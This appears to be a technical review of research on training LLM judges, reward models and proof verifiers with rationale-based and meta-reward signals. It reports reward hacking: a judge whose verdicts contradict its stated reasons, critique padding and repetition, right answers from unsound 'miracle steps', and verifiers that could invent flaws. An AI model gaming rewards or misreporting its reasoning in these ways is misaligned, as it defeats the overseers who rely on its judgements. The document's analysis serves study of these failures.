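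Over the whole benchmark, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of 19 models reached only about 0.4. R-Align's measure checks whether a judge has found the decisive factor, while rationale consistency counts every specific complaint, so these low scores can be consistent with Gemini 3 Pro's 5.6% on R-Align's measure, even though both results use the same source of human comments. A judge that finds the main error but misses three smaller ones passes R-Align's check but scores 0.25 on rationale consistency.

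The scores barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 replaced a Qwen model as the matcher. The models also ranked in a similar order on 207 pairs of creative writing with different annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85. However, every score still depends on how complete and accurate the list of human reasons is.

To train a judge, RationaleRM rewards it for putting the matched reasons near the top of its list. If H is the number of human reasons, then

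reason reward = (1/H) × the sum, over matched reasons, of (matches so far ÷ position in the list)

total reward = reason reward × verdict reward

where the verdict reward is 1 or 0. With four human reasons and matches in positions 1 and 3, the reason reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. With matches in positions 4 and 5, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. A wrong verdict earns nothing, and neither does a right verdict without a single matching reason. Partial credit lets GRPO distinguish between judgements that R-Align would simply pass or fail.

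Wang and colleagues also trained a judge with only the reward for reasons. The judge learned to list reasons that earned reward and then give a verdict that contradicted them. So sound reasons don't prove that the judge used them to decide. Multiplying the two rewards requires both the reasons and the verdict to be right, but a judge could still choose a winner first and write the reasons afterwards.

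The combined reward improved verdicts more than R-Align did. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1%, compared with 70.0% after verdict-only training. A 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7%. JudgeBench's labels are based on verifiable correctness, so this gain can't come from imitating annotators' tastes. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges detect subtle errors and resist stylistic cues, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points.

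Verdict-only training made the reasons worse here too, lowering rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The combined reward, which also rewards reasons, raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, which the judges hadn't trained on, verdict-only training lowered consistency from 0.24 to 0.17. The combined reward prevented that decline but left consistency almost unchanged at 0.25.

DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the flaws in individual reasons. After verdict-only training, 62% of the reasons were praise for one response with no comparison to the other, up from 18%. The judge seemed to pick a winner and then praise it. With the combined reward, the share fell to 0.05%. Part of that drop comes from how the team built the reference lists. The team had instructed GPT-5 to keep only points about problems and errors, so praise was unlikely to match anything on the lists.

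Finally, each kind of 30-billion-parameter judge trained a policy of the same size. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, the policy trained by the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% and the one trained by the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. On the hard prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The seven-point lead on creative writing is encouraging, but the misleading policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment also scored very well on those prompts, so someone would have to read the outputs to know whether the writing had improved.

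RationaleRM needs human comments for every training pair. R-Align needs a strong model to write or merge reference reasons. RM-NLHF trains a meta reward model to extend a limited set of human critiques. Other methods check parts of the judgement instead of using reference reasons.

### Right answers from bad reasoning in mathematics

The RM-NLHF team blamed lucky verdicts on the two-way choice. In contrast, they found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. But Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found so many right answers with invalid reasoning that they designed a reward to prevent them.

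Two policies were trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, one with a reward only for correct final answers and the other with a reward for the quality of the solution. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then checked solutions from both. The table counts the solutions with correct final answers from both policies combined.

| Problems | Right answers checked | Share with unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
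| MATH | 316 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. On the benchmark that both teams used, unsound reasoning was about a third as common as on the others. Those other benchmarks consist of competition problems, many of which are too hard for a 4-billion-parameter model.

Even 14% isn't extremely rare, and differences in definition probably explain some of the remaining discrepancy. The RM-NLHF team had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a reference solution. Mang and colleagues looked for any gap in rigour and sorted the gaps into six types. The most common was skipping a condition, for example by dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. Another was slips that don't affect the answer. A school teacher might give nearly full marks to a solution with either flaw.

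Other types of flaw are closer to a judge's lucky verdict. In a numerical coincidence, an invalid method happens to give the right number, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In a miracle step, a right result appears without a derivation. For example, a solution might derive x = −827 from a wrong equation and then state the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line. These two types made up 43 of the 131 flaws that Mang and colleagues classified for the answer-only policy. If the proportion were the same on MATH alone, roughly 5% of right answers there would have reasoning that couldn't have produced them.

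The models also differed. The RM-NLHF team included strong commercial systems, which make fewer such mistakes. Mang and colleagues gave four commercial models 32 problems that the small policy had never solved with sound reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because Mang and colleagues chose problems on which the small policy's reasoning had failed. The annotators also had trouble following some of o4-mini's solutions because they were so brief.

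In a further experiment on the cause, Mang and colleagues made the small policy give a final answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one far less often. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of unsound reasoning.

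Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some answers from its earlier training data, though they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Whatever the cause, the number of possible answers matters less than the number to which a model gives substantial probability before it starts reasoning. A pairwise judge has at most two such answers. The RM-NLHF explanation therefore still accounts for why judges are especially prone to reaching right verdicts for wrong reasons, but it overstates how much a large answer space protects against this.

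Their remedy also uses one model to supervise another. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each problem and scores sample solutions with it. A 4-billion-parameter rubric reward model learns to reproduce those scores and then provides the reward for training the policy. Its scores track soundness well, but 17.6% of correct answers with full marks still had unsound reasoning, and the policy receives the maximum reward for those answers.

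The policy trained with the rubric reward solved more AIME 2024 problems than the answer-only policy. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, it found at least one solution that Gemini accepted as sound for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7%. Counting any correct final answer, the figures were about 84% and 58%.

Gemini flagged 388 of the right-answer solutions that the annotators examined, but the annotators considered 93 of those sound. It also accepted 9 of the 304 solutions that they called unsound. Even this 3% error rate matters for the 1,024-attempt score, which requires only one accepted solution. If a policy wrote 50 unsound solutions with the right answer and Gemini's errors were independent, Gemini would have a 78% chance of accepting at least one. Eight of the nine wrongly accepted solutions came from the answer-only policy, so this error is unlikely to explain the rubric policy's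 lead.

Mang and colleagues also report that miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. That count excludes every solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so it omits any miracle steps the rubric failed to catch. The annotators' own labels don't have this gap. In the annotated sample, the rubric policy reached right answers with more sound solutions than the answer-only policy did (304 against 251), but with about as many unsound ones (153 against 152).

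## A scalar model grades a generative judge in DeepSeek-GRM and RM-NLHF

The filter in DeepSeek-GRM and the meta reward model that helps train RM-NLHF's judge are both scalar models, which take little compute to run because they don't write out reasons. The filter learned from labels that record only whether a verdict was right, while the meta reward model's labels also depend on what human annotators wrote.

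### How DeepSeek-GRM filters a vote

DeepSeek-GRM started from Google's Gemma-2-27B. For each prompt, it writes a list of weighted criteria, analyses the responses and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The last stage of its training rewarded only the verdict. When it compared responses, a judgement earned 1 if the response labelled best got the highest score, and −1 otherwise.

Any single judgement can go wrong by chance, so Liu and colleagues sample k of them, shuffle the order of the responses each time and add up the scores:

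total(i) = S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, k)

where S(i, j) is the score of response i in judgement j. With 32 judgements the totals can run from 32 to 320, so they can separate responses that would often tie on a ten-point scale.

The meta reward model, built from the same Gemma model, takes the prompt, the responses and one judgement, and returns a number. The system keeps the top half of the judgements by this number and adds up their scores.

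Liu and colleagues give an example in which two programs are meant to produce a sequence of numbers, and one has an extra term in its formula. The judge evaluated the pair three times.

| Judgement | Faulty program | Correct program | Meta reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total of all three | 20 | 27 | |
| Total without the first | 12 | 19 | |

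The first judgement contains the false claim that both programs have a mistake. Leaving that judgement out doesn't change the seven-point margin, because it gave both programs the same score.

Filtering made more difference across four benchmarks of preference and correctness. The table gives the judge's average accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One judgement, sampled at random | 67.9% |
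| One judgement, always taking the most probable next token | 69.9% |
| Total of 8 | 70.6% |
| Total of 32 | 71.0% |
| Total of the top 4 of 8 | 72.0% |
| Total of the top 16 of 32 | 72.8% |

Going from one random judgement to eight adds 2.7 points, but the next 24 add only 0.4, so the judge probably makes most of the remaining mistakes repeatedly. The filter adds 1.8 points more, so it must be removing some of these repeated mistakes.

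### What the filter learned from its labels

The meta reward model's training data consisted of judgements by an earlier DeepSeek model and by DeepSeek-GRM itself. Liu and colleagues left out judgements written with the right answer in the prompt, some of which had taken shortcuts in their reasoning. Each remaining judgement got a label z, which was 1 if the response that the preference label favoured had scored higher than every other response, and 0 otherwise. The loss was

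loss = −z·log p − (1 − z)·log(1 − p)

where p is the meta reward model's estimate of the probability that the verdict is right.

This loss pushes p towards the share of similar judgements that had the right verdict. Suppose judgements praising bullet points were right 70% of the time in the training data, and nothing else in the input helps to predict which ones. The best value of p for them is then 0.7, whether or not bullet points have anything to do with quality. Sound reasons usually lead to right verdicts more often than unsound ones, so the filter can still learn to score them higher. But if a shortcut leads to the right verdict just as often as careful reading, these labels don't train the model to prefer careful reading.

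The labels also treat every tie as a wrong verdict. In the two-program example, the meta reward model may have given the first judgement −15.8 because of its false claim about the correct program, or only because both programs scored 8.

The filter can do harm, as an invented vote shows. The question is again the one about boiling water on a mountain, but this time the wrong answer is in bullet points and the right answer is in a paragraph. The judge evaluates the pair four times.

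| Judgement | Wrong answer, in bullet points | Right answer, in a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| First, cites the factual error | 3 | 8 |
| Second, cites the factual error | 4 | 7 |
| Third, praises the bullet points | 8 | 6 |
| Fourth, praises the bullet points | 7 | 6 |
| Total of all four | 22 | 27 |

Without a filter, the right answer wins. A filter that scores sound reasons highly keeps the first two judgements, and the right answer wins by 15 to 7. But a filter trained on data in which bullet points usually accompanied the better response might keep the last two, so the wrong answer would win by 15 to 12.

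The meta reward model has another way to do well on its labels without assessing reasons. It takes the responses as input along with the judgement, so it could predict which response is better and favour the judgements that agree. The filter would then be acting as an ordinary scalar reward model. Liu and colleagues published results that allow a rough check, because they also trained a scalar reward model from the same Gemma model and tried keeping only the top judgement of 32.

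| Benchmark | Total of all 32 | Top judgement only | Top 16 of 32 | Scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 88.5% | 88.5% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| PPE Preference | 65.3% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| PPE Correctness | 60.4% | 65.2% | 63.2% | 66.7% |
| RMB | 69.7% | 65.2% | 70.3% | 57.9% |

Keeping only the top judgement gives the meta reward model the most influence. On three of the four benchmarks, this moved accuracy towards the scalar reward model's, which on RMB meant a loss of 4.5 points. This is what one would expect if the filter were partly choosing between responses by itself, though four benchmarks are too few to be sure. A direct test would keep the scores in each judgement, replace the reasons with bad ones and check whether the meta reward model's rating of the judgement fell.

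The total from the 16 judgements the filter kept beat the unfiltered total on all four benchmarks. A filter can help without understanding the judge's reasons, as long as it makes different mistakes from the judge.

The accuracy of the preference labels also limits the filter. In one published case, a user complains that a chatbot's cryptocurrency prices are out of date. In one reply, the chatbot says it has no live data and explains where to find prices, while in the other it gives a new table of "real-time" prices. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the first reply by 7 to 5. The label favours the second, so Liu and colleagues count the verdict as a failure. If the prices were invented, as seems likely, the judge chose the better reply. This case comes from a test set, but a similar label in training data would lead a meta reward model to discard judgements favouring the honest answer.

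Giving the judge outside information made a much larger difference than filtering. On PPE Correctness, where each question has a checkable answer, including the correct answer in the prompt raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy from 59.8% to 91.6%.

Liu and colleagues also compared filtering with using a larger judge. The 27-billion-parameter judge scored 89.8% on RewardBench with eight judgements and the filter, while a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4% with a single judgement. The larger version had much less training as a judge and no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that sampling is generally a better use of computing power than a larger model.

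All of these results come from fixed sets of responses. Liu and colleagues left policy training with DeepSeek-GRM to future work, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the filter.

### From a human critique to the judge's reward

RM-NLHF tries to give its meta reward model, MetaRM, information about the reasons for a preference, which a preference label doesn't contain. This information originally comes from HelpSteer3's human critiques, which cover 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs.

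When gpt-5-mini compares the judge's critique with the human one, it counts only decisive arguments, and two of them match if they make the same point about the same response. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, gpt-5-mini ignores the rest of the human critique. The similarity score is then

P = matches ÷ arguments in the judge's critique

R = matches ÷ arguments in the human critique

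similarity = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose the annotator found one fatal error. If the judge names that error and one other decisive argument, P is 1/2, R is 1 and the similarity is 0.67. If it names the error and two other decisive arguments, the similarity is 0.50. The reasons pass only if the similarity is above 0.5, so the second judgement fails even though the judge found the error.

The judge's reward on these pairs is

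- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the reasons pass,
- 1 if the verdict is right and the reasons fail.

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much good reasons count. Wang and colleagues give no credit for reasons when the verdict is wrong because they found that wrong verdicts almost never had sound reasons. This rule also limits the damage from a mistaken similarity score, which cannot give a wrong verdict a higher reward than a right one.

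But it means that a verdict that is right by luck still gets much of the reward. For the eight judgements of the original mountain pair, with λ at 1 and perfect grading, GRPO gives an advantage of +1.12 to the three that cite the factual error, −0.16 to the three that cite the bullet points and −1.44 to the two with the wrong verdict. Training therefore discourages the bullet-point judgements only slightly. With λ at 0.5, their advantage is +0.11, so training makes them more probable. R-Align's stricter reward gives them −0.77.

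MetaRM, which predicts this reward for pairs without human critiques, is a copy of the judge with a final layer that outputs one number. It learns by minimising the squared error. For a right verdict on one of those pairs, the judge earns

reward = 1 + max(0, MetaRM's prediction − 1)

and a wrong verdict still earns 0. *EnGRICH* criticises this use of human critiques because one number can't tell the judge which points it missed.

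MetaRM's number also mixes two questions. Let c be MetaRM's estimate of the chance that a verdict is right, and s its estimate of the chance that the reasons pass if it is. Ignoring badly formatted outputs, the prediction with the lowest squared error is

prediction = c·(1 + λ·s)

When this prediction is used in training, the preference label has already confirmed that the verdict is right, so the fair bonus would be λ·s, which is 0.6 when λ is 1 and s is 0.6. If MetaRM gives the verdict a 90% chance of being right, it predicts 1.44 and the judge gets a bonus of 0.44. If it gives the verdict a 60% chance, it predicts 0.96 and the judge gets no bonus. The judge can therefore lose credit for sound reasons just because the pair is hard for MetaRM to assess.

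MetaRM can have a large influence on easy pairs. If all eight verdicts in a group are right, training on verdicts alone gives no signal, because every reward is the same. With MetaRM, differences in the bonus are the only signal. If four judgements get a bonus of 0.30 and four get 0.32, GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Training can therefore improve the reasons even when the verdicts are already right, but GRPO also magnifies small errors in MetaRM's predictions.

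### The test on 49 critiques

Wang and colleagues used their 49 hand-labelled critiques to choose the similarity score. The table shows how often each model matched their labels when it assessed a critique directly, compared it with all the human arguments, or compared it with only the core ones.

| Model | Asked directly | All arguments compared | Core arguments compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 (73%) | 42 (86%) | 45 (92%) |
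| gpt-5-mini | 24 (49%) | 38 (78%) | 42 (86%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 (27%) | 37 (76%) | 36 (73%) |

The human critique helps most when the grader is weak. With it, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rises from well below chance to about 75%.

A model that approved all 49 critiques would match GPT-4o mini's score of 13 if exactly 13 were sound. Rejecting every critique would then give 36 right answers, as many as Gemini got when asked directly. Wang and colleagues don't report how many critiques were sound, so readers can't tell whether to compare 42 right answers with a baseline of about 25 or one as high as 36.

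With only 49 critiques, the 95% confidence interval for 42 out of 49 is wide, from about 73% to 93%. There is strong evidence that gpt-5-mini does better with the human critique than without it, but its four-critique advantage from using only core arguments could be chance. Choosing the best method on these same 49 critiques also tends to inflate its score slightly.

If the 86% figure is right, about one in seven of the scores that MetaRM learns from is wrong. If gpt-5-mini makes both kinds of error equally often, its J is 0.71. By the product rule, a MetaRM that reproduced gpt-5-mini's labels with 86% accuracy would have a J of 0.51 and would be wrong about the reasons in roughly a quarter of cases. That estimate is too pessimistic if gpt-5-mini's errors are mostly random, because MetaRM can average them out. It is more realistic if the errors follow a pattern, for example if gpt-5-mini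 regularly fails to match a technical point with the same point in everyday language.

Even a perfect comparison with the human critiques would penalize a judge for pointing out a real error that the annotators missed.

### Keeping MetaRM up to date

A judge's critiques change as it trains, so a MetaRM trained only on early ones may misjudge later ones. Wang and colleagues therefore update MetaRM at every step. The judge writes eight judgements for each pair in the batch, and gpt-5-mini scores the judgements for pairs that have a human critique. MetaRM trains on these scores and then grades the remaining judgements before the judge trains.

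This works without new human critiques because the existing ones describe the responses, not the judge. An annotator's remark that response B gets a date wrong is as useful for grading a judgement at training step 1,000 as at step 1.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect by comparing MetaRM's grades with similarity scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro on separate HelpSteer3 pairs. A frozen MetaRM started about as accurate as an updated one but became steadily less accurate during training, while the updated one stayed accurate. Since Gemini's scores use the human critiques, this check doesn't depend on gpt-5-mini, whose scores MetaRM learns from. But it covers only HelpSteer3, so it can't show whether MetaRM remains accurate on the mathematics, code and safety data it also grades.

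In a smaller experiment, RM-NLHF hid the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3 and tried different rewards on that half. It kept the reward based on human critiques for the other half. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for judges built from two starting models.

| Reward on the half without critiques | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 52.1% | 57.6% |
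| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Verdict and frozen MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Verdict and updated MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Updated MetaRM without the verdict | 55.8% | 61.4% |

Updating MetaRM gained less than a point over freezing it. These runs lasted only 150 steps, though, and the benefit should grow in longer runs as the frozen model gets worse. Updating too aggressively can lower accuracy. When MetaRM trained at twice the learning rate and for two passes over each batch, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell to 54.1%.

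In the second row, the reward covers reasons on one half of the data and only verdicts on the other. Wang and colleagues call this combination catastrophic and report that it did even worse than verdict-only training on both halves. They blame conflicting rewards. GRPO compares judgements only with others on the same pair, so the conflict can't simply be that one half gives higher rewards. It may be that one half discourages lucky verdicts while the other encourages them, but that would normally produce a result between those of using either reward throughout, and the experiment doesn't explain why the mixture did worse than both.

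The last row shows results for judges trained without preference labels on half the data. The Qwen judge did slightly better, but the Llama judge lost more than two points. On RewardBench 2, the Llama judge scored 35.6%, compared with 52.0% when its reward also used the labels. A scalar model that is useful as a bonus can therefore be an unreliable replacement for outside labels.

### How the judge exploited its reward

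Using human critiques didn't stop the judge from exploiting its reward. At first, Wang and colleagues rewarded recall, the share of the human arguments that the judge mentioned. Recall with Gemini had been the most accurate measure in the test, matching 46 of the 49 labels. But in training, the judge learned to list a huge number of criticisms so that some would match, and its benchmark scores fell as its reward rose.

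The final similarity score penalises unmatched arguments, so long lists no longer raise the reward. In longer runs, the judge exploited another weakness by repeating the same criticism many times. Its critiques became extremely long and received higher rewards for their reasons, while its verdicts got worse. Wang and colleagues then instructed gpt-5-mini to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a similarity of zero.

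A test on 49 ordinary critiques couldn't have revealed either weakness, because the judge hadn't yet learned to write critiques like these. Wang and colleagues noticed the problems because the reward for reasons rose while the accuracy of the verdicts fell. A trick that raised the reward without lowering accuracy would be harder to spot.

### Did better reasons make a better judge?

In the main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter judge trained on all 164,062 pairs. Wang and colleagues report an overall score of 0.6481 for RM-NLHF and 0.6158 without the reward for reasons. These scores aren't comparable because the first averages six benchmarks and the second averages seven. Averaging the individual results over seven benchmarks gives the following scores.

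| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | 63.4% |
| No reward for reasons | 61.6% |
| Reasons rewarded even when the verdict is wrong | 62.8% |
| MetaRM also trained on pairs without human critiques | 63.3% |

The gain from rewarding reasons is therefore 1.9 points, not 3.2. It is still fairly convincing because accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

Rewarding the judge's reasons when its verdict was wrong lowered its score by 0.6 points and didn't produce better reasons. At first, its critiques grew closer to the human ones about as quickly as in the standard version, but later they stopped improving or got worse.

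In the last row, MetaRM also learned from pairs that had only a preference label. Every correct verdict on those pairs got the same target, halfway between the rewards for good and bad reasons. Like the labelling in DeepSeek-GRM, this treats sound and lucky judgements alike. Wang and colleagues conclude that training MetaRM on HelpSteer3 alone works better, but the difference is only a tenth of a point when both averages cover the same benchmarks. The extra labels seem to have done little harm, perhaps because MetaRM was still learning about reasons from the human critiques.

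There is also some evidence that the critiques improved. Wang and colleagues gave each judge's critiques to Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to combine two responses into a better one, making only the changes the critique called for. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the edited programs were correct 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the verdict-only judge's. RM-NLHF picked the two responses in both cases, so the difference should come from the critiques, as long as Gemini followed its instructions and didn't fix other mistakes.

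The judges differed more when they had to pick the best program themselves. Single programs from the policy were correct 77.1% of the time. When the verdict-only judge chose among two, four and eight programs, accuracy fell to 76.3%, 75.8% and 75.0%. With RM-NLHF, it was 77.0%, 81.0% and 86.0%. A judge that does worse with more programs to choose from probably has a systematic preference for some kind of faulty program, which a larger selection is more likely to contain. On mathematics problems, selection by either judge was more accurate than a single answer, and RM-NLHF led by less than two points.

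### The policies trained by the two judges

Each judge was then used to train a 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps, and four language models compared the two policies' answers on Arena-Hard-V2. On average, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.33% of the comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge won 39.41%, and the rest were ties. The RM-NLHF policy also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its lead.

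The size of the lead depended heavily on which model made the comparison. It was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro and 17 with GPT-5.1, but less than six with either Qwen3-Max-Thinking or Kimi K2.5. All four agree on the winner, which is reassuring, but in the experiment with gpt-oss-120b several language models had also agreed in approving misleading answers. That run lasted up to 1,200 steps, and the 100 steps used here may be too few for a policy to discover this kind of strategy. The policies also trained on prompts from HelpSteer3, the only part of the data where the judge was trained directly on human critiques. A longer run on other prompts, with people rating the answers, would be a harder test.

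The extra supervision made each training step 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one. These increases apply when gpt-5-mini scores critiques while the judge is still writing others. If the two tasks run one after the other, the increases are 85% and 33%. Running gpt-5-mini also adds to the cost, because it has to make more than half a million comparisons over the 1,200 steps of the main run.

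Wang and colleagues discuss two remaining gaps between their theory and their system. Good human critiques are expensive, and measuring similarity with only 86% accuracy makes the judge worse than it could be and its training less stable. They believe they have solved the stability problem by giving no credit for reasons after a wrong verdict. But that rule doesn't prevent errors in grading the reasons behind right verdicts, which are the cases the system was built to address.

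They also acknowledge that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit people from other regions or cultures, and that their method doesn't directly apply to open-ended tasks that have neither human critiques nor checkable answers. To avoid paying for an external model, they suggest that larger judges could calculate how similar their own critiques are to human ones, but such a judge would then be computing part of its own reward.

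## DeepSeekMath-V2 and its checker of the proof checker

A mathematical proof often has no final number to compare with an answer key, so training a model to write proofs requires a way to evaluate the proofs themselves. In November 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a chain of three roles in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The generator, which is the policy, writes a proof. The verifier, a judge, lists the proof's errors and scores it. The meta-verifier, a generative meta reward model, checks whether those errors exist and justify the score.

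### Where the expert labels enter

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a serious gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and writes an analysis that ends in a score. If s is the experts' score and s′ is the verifier's, then

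reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where the format term is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. This is verdict-only training with partial credit.

To train the meta-verifier, experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, also as 0, 0.5 or 1. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, and its rating then became a third term in the verifier's reward:

reward = format × score term × meta-score

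At this stage, the verifier trained on both sets of expert labels, so it can check both proofs and analyses of proofs.

The generator trains without expert labels. It writes a proof followed by an evaluation of that proof, and the verifier grades both:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × meta-score)

If the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator gets a reward of 0.24 for an honest self-evaluation and nothing for claiming the proof is perfect. But the reward measures honesty by agreement with the verifier's score, so when the generator reports a fatal error that the verifier has missed, its reward falls from 1 to 0.76.

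| Stage | Source of the training labels |
|---|---|
| First verifier | Expert scores for proofs |
| Meta-verifier | Expert ratings of the verifier's analyses |
| Second verifier | Both kinds of expert label, plus the meta-verifier's ratings |
| Generator | The verifier's scores and meta-scores |
| Later verifiers | Experts at first, then only automatic labels in the last two iterations |

DeepSeek repeated the cycle several times. Each generator started from the latest verifier, and each later verifier started from a model that could both write and check proofs. The final model also does both, so it has the same risk of shared errors as the self-rewarding models.

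### What the product rewards

Suppose a proof has a fatal error and a separate minor gap, and the experts give it 0. The table shows what different analyses earn if the format is right and the meta-verifier follows its instructions perfectly.

| Flaws that the analysis names | Verifier's score | Score term | Meta-score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
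| The fatal error and an invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the minor gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the minor gap | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the score term alone, an invented flaw earns as much as the real one. The product removes that reward completely.

A verifier that misses the fatal error and names only the minor gap earns half the reward, whether it gives the proof 0.5 or 0. A score of 0.5 is half a point higher than the experts' score. A score of 0 matches the experts' score, but the meta-verifier marks the verifier down because a minor gap doesn't justify a 0.

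GRPO can reinforce an analysis that earns only half the reward. If one of eight analyses finds the fatal error, three name only the minor gap and four invent a flaw, their respective advantages are +1.98, +0.54 and −0.90. Training then makes the verifier more likely to name only the minor gap. Once most analyses find the fatal error, half the reward is below average, so GRPO no longer reinforces naming only the minor gap.

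An analysis can also earn the full reward by naming a trivial flaw. If the experts gave the proof 0.5, an analysis that misses their objection but finds another small omission satisfies both terms. An analysis that presents the minor gap as fatal also earns the full reward whenever the meta-verifier accepts the exaggeration.

These outcomes follow from the meta-verifier's instructions, which tell it to check only the flaws an analysis names. An analysis that reports no errors therefore counts as reasonable even when the proof has obvious ones. Only the score term penalises a missed flaw, and only if the label is right.

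### A gain measured by the meta-verifier

After the verifier was trained with the product, the average meta-score of its analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The written analyses still matter because the generator uses them to revise its proofs.

However, the meta-verifier produced this score, and the verifier had just been trained to raise it. If the meta-verifier tends to accept one kind of invented flaw, the verifier could raise its average by inventing more flaws of that kind. Ratings from before and after this stage, by experts who hadn't supplied the training labels, would show whether this happened, but Shao and colleagues don't report any. They report expert evidence only on the automatic labels and the finished proofs.

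The same reward has spread to other subjects. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) uses it to train a verifier that explains what is wrong with an image.

### Labelling proofs without people

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to review. This saves time, but a person who starts from a list of suspected errors may be less likely to find one that isn't on it.

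They then automated the work:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model writes m meta-checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the proof goes to experts or is dropped.

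Repetition helps when a flaw is hard to spot but not invisible. If each analysis has an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of n analyses finds it is

1 − 0.7ⁿ

which is 94% for eight analyses.

The threshold k guards against false alarms. Suppose each analysis of a sound proof has a 5% chance of reporting an invented flaw that survives the meta-checks. With eight analyses, 34% of sound proofs would get too low a label if k were 1, but only 6% would if k were 2. Raising k to 2 also lowers the chance of labelling the real flaw from 94% to 74%, but most of the proofs that account for this drop go to experts or are discarded, so they aren't falsely approved.

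None of this reveals a flaw that every copy of the verifier overlooks. Suppose 90% of flawed proofs have an error that each analysis has a 30% chance of finding, and the other 10% have an error that no analysis finds. Eight analyses would miss 15% of the flawed proofs. Sixty-four would still miss 10%, and those proofs would all get a label of 1.

The next verifier then learns from those labels to mark such proofs correct, and the generator receives the maximum reward for writing more of them.

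Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they don't publish the rate of agreement or the values of n, m and k. The most useful figure would be how often an expert, working without the verifier's analyses, finds an error in a proof labelled 1. Another safeguard is to take some labels from outside the chain, as *LeanPRM* (2026) does with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

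### The contest results

The strongest evidence for the whole chain comes from competitions, because experts graded the proofs. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
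| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, while the best human contestant scored 90. It reached gold-medal level at both olympiads.

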